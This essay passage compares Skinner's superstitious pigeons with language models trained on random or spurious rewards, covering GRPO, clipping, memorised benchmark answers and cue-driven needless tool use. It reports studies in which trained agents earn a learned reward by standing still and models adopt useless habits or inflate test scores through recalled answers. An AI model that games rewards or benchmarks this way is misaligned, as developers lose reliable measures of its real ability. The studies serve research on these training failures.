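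In some of the small tasks Chen and colleagues built to study this, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In recordings of agents that walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good sign of success, so a program that learns what to reward from these recordings may learn to reward calm water. An agent trained on that reward could earn it by standing still anywhere.

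Chen and colleagues trained each method five times per task from different random starts. A method's score depended mostly on how often its learned reward favored the wrong feature. A method that chose the most informative recordings for a person to rank had the highest average on five of the six tasks. On a task with lava, it averaged 17.65, against 8.70 for the standard method. Chen and colleagues described the statistical evidence as not particularly strong because there were so few runs.

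These results also suggest that comparing learners won't always separate chance errors from errors caused by misleading training. When training fits two explanations equally well, luck can decide which one a learner picks, so errors from misleading training can also differ between learners. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) reports that agents playing deceptive video games seemed to learn "superstitions" and compares them to Skinner's pigeons. This behavior could come from chance or from misleading training. To find out which, someone would have to change the game so that the suspected feature and the reward no longer go together.

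In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) automated this kind of check. They use the example of someone who always hears a rooster before sunrise and could learn whether the rooster causes the sunrise by moving somewhere without roosters. Their method rewards an agent for producing the supposed cause without the supposed effect, then relearns the causal model with the new data. They report that this led to better models than data from random behavior.

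Random exploration can fail because the situation that would reveal the mistake may be hard to reach. If reaching it takes 20 particular choices in a row, each between two actions, random behavior will succeed about once in a million attempts. The requirement that an algorithm keep exploring can therefore be hard to meet in practice.

Volodin and colleagues also show that when a learner can't observe everything relevant, two policies may lead to different causal models however much data each collects. The greedy pigeon is a simple example of how a policy can limit the evidence, because it would learn nothing about standing still from more sessions of turning. If it stood still for the first time just before a meal, its estimate for standing still would jump from 0 to 1 and it would stop turning, at least for a while.

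## What happens when language models are trained on random or misleading rewards?

A simulated pigeon that can only turn or stand still has a policy of one number. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its much larger policy gives a probability to every token that could come next. The nearest equivalent of Skinner's clock is to reward a language model at random. Researchers have done this by tossing a coin for each answer instead of checking it, and some of the models got much better at math.

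### How scores change the model

Most of these experiments use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, normally 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

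advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The same advantage applies to every token in an answer, so training also reinforces any useless steps in a correct answer.

With random reward, the expected advantage of any answer is zero, whether it is right or wrong. A single run can still drift by luck, as the simulated pigeon did when its food didn't depend on its behavior. Unlike Skinner's clock, the coin can reward some answers in a group and not others, and GRPO changes the model only when rewards differ within a group. If every answer earned a reward, all the advantages would be zero and the model wouldn't change.

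### Better math from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much it improved with each of five kinds of reward.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
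| Correct answer | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the instructions asked for | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards raised accuracy by nearly three quarters as much as training with correct rewards. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 percentage points whether the chance of a reward was 70 percent, 30 percent or 0.1 percent, though at different speeds. When no answer could earn a reward, accuracy did not change.

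The wrong labels are an example of misleading reward because they rewarded incorrect answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these labels were close to the right answer, so the model still had to reason mostly correctly to match them.

The same random rewards did little for two other families of models, Llama and OLMo, and made some of them worse. Qwen's gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a contest whose questions are newer than any of the models, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

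Before training, 65 percent of Qwen's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the program's output to 15 decimal places, and gave the correct answer. Its answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent for its answers in words alone. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90 percent.

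To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues changed how often the model used it. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points, without any training, when it was made to begin every answer by saying it would use Python. The same opening lowered one Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points. In another experiment, they rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, and the gain from the format reward disappeared. But on MATH-500, the gain from wrong labels persisted under the same restriction, so code can't be the only useful habit that training strengthened.

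During training, a coin flip decided the reward whether or not the answer used code. The growing use of code therefore fits the definition of superstitious behavior, although it was useful on the test. Why random rewards increased the use of code instead of reducing it still needs an explanation. Shao and colleagues reject one possibility, that most of the rewarded answers were right, because most of the penalized answers would then have been right too.

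### Does clipping favor old habits?

Their own explanation involves clipping, a part of GRPO. GRPO often updates the model several times on the same batch of answers. Once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value when the model wrote the answer, clipping removes the push to move it further in the same direction. The table shows where the push would stop with a limit of 20 percent.

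| Original probability | Push upward stops at | Push downward stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Never, because the limit would be 108% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

A token that starts with a probability of 90 percent can never reach clipping's upper limit, but it can reach the lower one. Over many random rewards, clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of very likely tokens but no increases. This would strengthen whatever the model already tended to write, which in Qwen's case was often code.

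Shao and colleagues tested the idea by turning clipping off, or by updating the model only once per batch so that clipping had no effect. Over 650 training steps, code use did not rise as it had with clipping, and accuracy did not reliably improve. But repeated runs without clipping varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance. So accuracy can improve without clipping, though clipping may make gains more consistent.

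There were also few runs with clipping. In the two-action example, a habit that starts at 65 percent takes over in 65 percent of runs by luck alone. If code use drifted the same way, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of it rising at all four reward probabilities that Shao and colleagues tried. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the training and also got a noticeable gain from random reward, which makes luck a less likely explanation. A better test would start several dozen runs from the same model and measure code use at the end of each. Drift alone should leave the average near 65 percent, but a bias from clipping should raise it.

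In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues calculated how large the bias from clipping could be and concluded that it is too weak to improve the model directly. In their analysis, clipping makes the model more certain of the answers it already gives most often, but this doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also reported gains from random reward in Llama models, where Shao and colleagues had found little or none.

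### Did the model remember the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems, since Alibaba had trained it on huge amounts of web text. They gave the model only the first 60 percent of each problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, and 53.6 percent of its continuations contained the correct answer. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model could complete any of the problems.

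This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of the test, but it doesn't show that random reward works through memory. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. When they trained Qwen on these, it improved steadily with correct reward, while random reward made the training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

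The researchers concluded that Qwen's gains on MATH-500 came from remembered answers. However, the new problems are also long strings of sums, fractions and powers, unlike those in MATH-500, so a habit that helps with ordinary competition problems may not help with them.

Part of the gain may not have been an improvement in ability. The chat format that normally surrounds a question made Qwen much less accurate, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the level it could already reach without that format. Similarly, Shao and colleagues report in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over its default prompt, almost as much as random reward did.

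In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the remembered answers inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers copied the activity of individual layers from a trained Qwen model into the original to see whether the original would then answer correctly. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Llama showed no such pattern. By strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers, they could also raise or lower Qwen's accuracy on problems it seemed to have memorized.

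These interventions are good evidence that Qwen can retrieve stored answers and that its training affected how readily it did so. They are weaker evidence about coin-toss rewards, because part of the analysis used models trained on wrong labels. Yan and colleagues also chose MATH-500 and MinervaMath to study memorization because accuracy changed most on them. Yet in the test with incomplete problems, Qwen completed only one of the 272 MinervaMath problems exactly. It could have remembered an answer without remembering the wording of the question, but a large gain in accuracy isn't in itself evidence of memorization.

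The memory and clipping explanations are also partly compatible. Memory could explain what random reward strengthened in Qwen, but another mechanism, such as clipping or drift, would have to explain why random reward strengthened it. That mechanism alone would not explain why the strengthened habit improved the model's score.

### The same answers for two learners

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on the model's initial accuracy. If six of its eight answers are right and a fair coin determines which are rewarded, one wrong answer will be rewarded on average. If only two are right, three wrong answers will be rewarded on average. A stronger model therefore has fewer mistakes that random rewards can reinforce. But on average, three right answers also go unrewarded in the first case, compared with one in the second. High accuracy might therefore protect a model from harm,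 but it is harder to see how it would produce a large gain.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mix of right and wrong answers is enough to explain the result. They used two versions of the same OLMo model, one saved after training on 3.9 trillion tokens of general text and the other after a further 5 billion tokens from a more selective collection. Each version wrote a set of answers to arithmetic problems, and both versions then learned from each set, with the same coin tosses. The researchers ran each combination 16 times.

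| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the best run | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set, although both learners had received coin-flip rewards for exactly the same mistakes. Mao and colleagues conclude that the starting model matters in a way that the quality of its answers doesn't reflect.

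However, when the later version learned from the earlier one's answers, a single run accounted for nearly all of its average gain of 4.5 points. That run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 on average, no more than the earlier version did. The comparison is more convincing for training on the later version's own answers, because the later version's average gain would still be close to 12 points without its best run.

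In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless strings of tokens. Some prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Others contained only the meaningless tokens. In both cases, the model started at 20.5 percent accuracy on real problems. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 percent, although this training included no real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

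Recall of particular answers cannot easily explain this result, because the training prompts contained no problems. The instruction probably led the model to write the kind of text it associates with solving math problems, and some of the coin tosses then strengthened useful features of that text. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already work out. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Clay and colleagues in which Qwen improved under random reward when it trained on math questions. When it trained on general chatbot prompts instead, it improved little on one math test and got worse on another.

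Training on random rewards gives unpredictable results. Across 12 saved versions of OLMo from the later stage of its training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions averaged a gain of more than 10 points. The largest average gain came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59 and 77.5 percent. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but picking out a successful run afterward requires an answer key.

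A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that the cause of the gains is still unresolved because the experiments differ in their models, prompts and clipping. But the experiments all show that the habits a model has before this training strongly influence how random reward changes it.

### An irrelevant cue for searching the web

Random rewards are unrelated to what the model writes, but accurate rewards in ordinary training can also teach it a useless habit if something irrelevant regularly accompanies the behavior that earns them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created this situation with a Qwen model that could search the web or run Python code. They used GRPO to train it on 500 factual questions, which searching helps to answer, and 500 math problems, which may require calculation, and rewarded correct answers.

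In each run, they added a cue to every factual question and to none of the math problems. One cue was a made-up web index number placed before the question. They then tested the model on math problems, which don't require a search, with and without the cue. The table shows how much the cue increased searching on two sets of these problems.

| Cue in training | Increase on DeepMath (points) | Increase on GSM8K (points) |
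|---|---|---|
| Made-up web index number | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer between two tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 7.7 | 20.1 |

The largest increase was from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. After training without cues, adding cues to the test problems increased searching by at most 1.8 percentage points. A needless search doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, so a developer who checked only the answers could miss the habit.

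Searching helped the model earn rewards on factual questions, and the cue predicted which questions were factual, so this isn't accidental reinforcement in Skinner's sense. It more closely resembles the case of the game-playing agent that learns to run to the right. In both cases, more training on the same kind of data would not have corrected the mistake.

Yang and colleagues then weakened the connection between the answer-tag cue and factual questions. When 80 percent of the questions with the cue were factual, the cue still increased searching on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70 percent, the effect disappeared. They ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold may not be reliable.

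Cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, did not have a comparable effect when they accompanied the math problems. They hardly increased the model's use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, since the model had learned to use search well but had made little progress in math.

Improvement during training may matter more than competence. Before training, the model correctly answered about 58 percent of the DeepMath problems and 25 percent of the factual questions. After training without cues, it correctly answered about 56 and 55 percent. It was then about equally good at both, but only its factual answers had improved. A cue may become a reason to use a tool only while training is making the model more likely to use that tool, since that is when there is new credit to assign.

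The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the programming cues accompanied factual questions, they increased needless searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the model was learning to search. The model probably already associated web indexes and references with looking things up. These experiments used only one model and two tools, so they can't show how general either condition is.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary. Each unnecessary use lowered the reward by half a point, so a correct answer with one needless search received 0.5 instead of 1. Searching on math problems fell to 0.3 percent or less with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. The penalty works because needless searches now reduce the reward, whereas the original reward ignored them. But the published results with the penalty cover only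 math problems, so they don't show whether the model still searched when it needed to. That would depend on how well the judge could tell necessary searches from needless ones.

### Pigeons and language models

In both pigeons and models, existing tendencies influence which behaviors develop when reward does not depend on behavior. Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons all developed similar movements along the hopper wall, although the food did not depend on these movements. Under random reward, Qwen used code more often, having already used it in about two thirds of its answers. The Llama models had not used code for these problems and did not start.

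Staddon and Simmelhag's imaginary mice were white because the first mice were white. Qwen is more like a small colony in which only 65 percent of the mice are white at the start. Even without selection, one color can eventually take over by chance, and the more common color is more likely to do so. The final color would depend on the starting population and luck. The varied results of training with random rewards also suggest that both matter.

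The comparison is also limited because a language model has no hunger and never receives its reward the way a pigeon eats grain. The training program only uses the score to change the model after it has finished an answer. The leading alternative to accidental reinforcement as an explanation for the pigeons' behavior, that food itself brings out food-related behavior, therefore has no counterpart in the model.

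A pigeon's tendencies come from a feeding repertoire it shares with other pigeons, while a model's come from its training text. Two versions of OLMo with nearly the same training responded very differently to the same random rewards. There is no reason to expect a similarly small addition to pigeons' experience to change their responses as much.

Timing also matters less in training the model. A pigeon's food follows some responses more closely than others, which is essential to Skinner's account and to later theories about delayed reinforcement. GRPO gives the first and last tokens of an answer the same credit. It also compares several answers to the same question, while a pigeon can do only one thing before each meal. If clipping does cause some of the gains, they depend on a feature of the algorithm that nobody has shown in pigeons.

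For these reasons, Qwen's results don't show what happened in Skinner's cages, and the evidence against accidental reinforcement in pigeons doesn't rule it out in language models. In a language model, any lasting effect of a random reward has to come from the way the training program updates the model.
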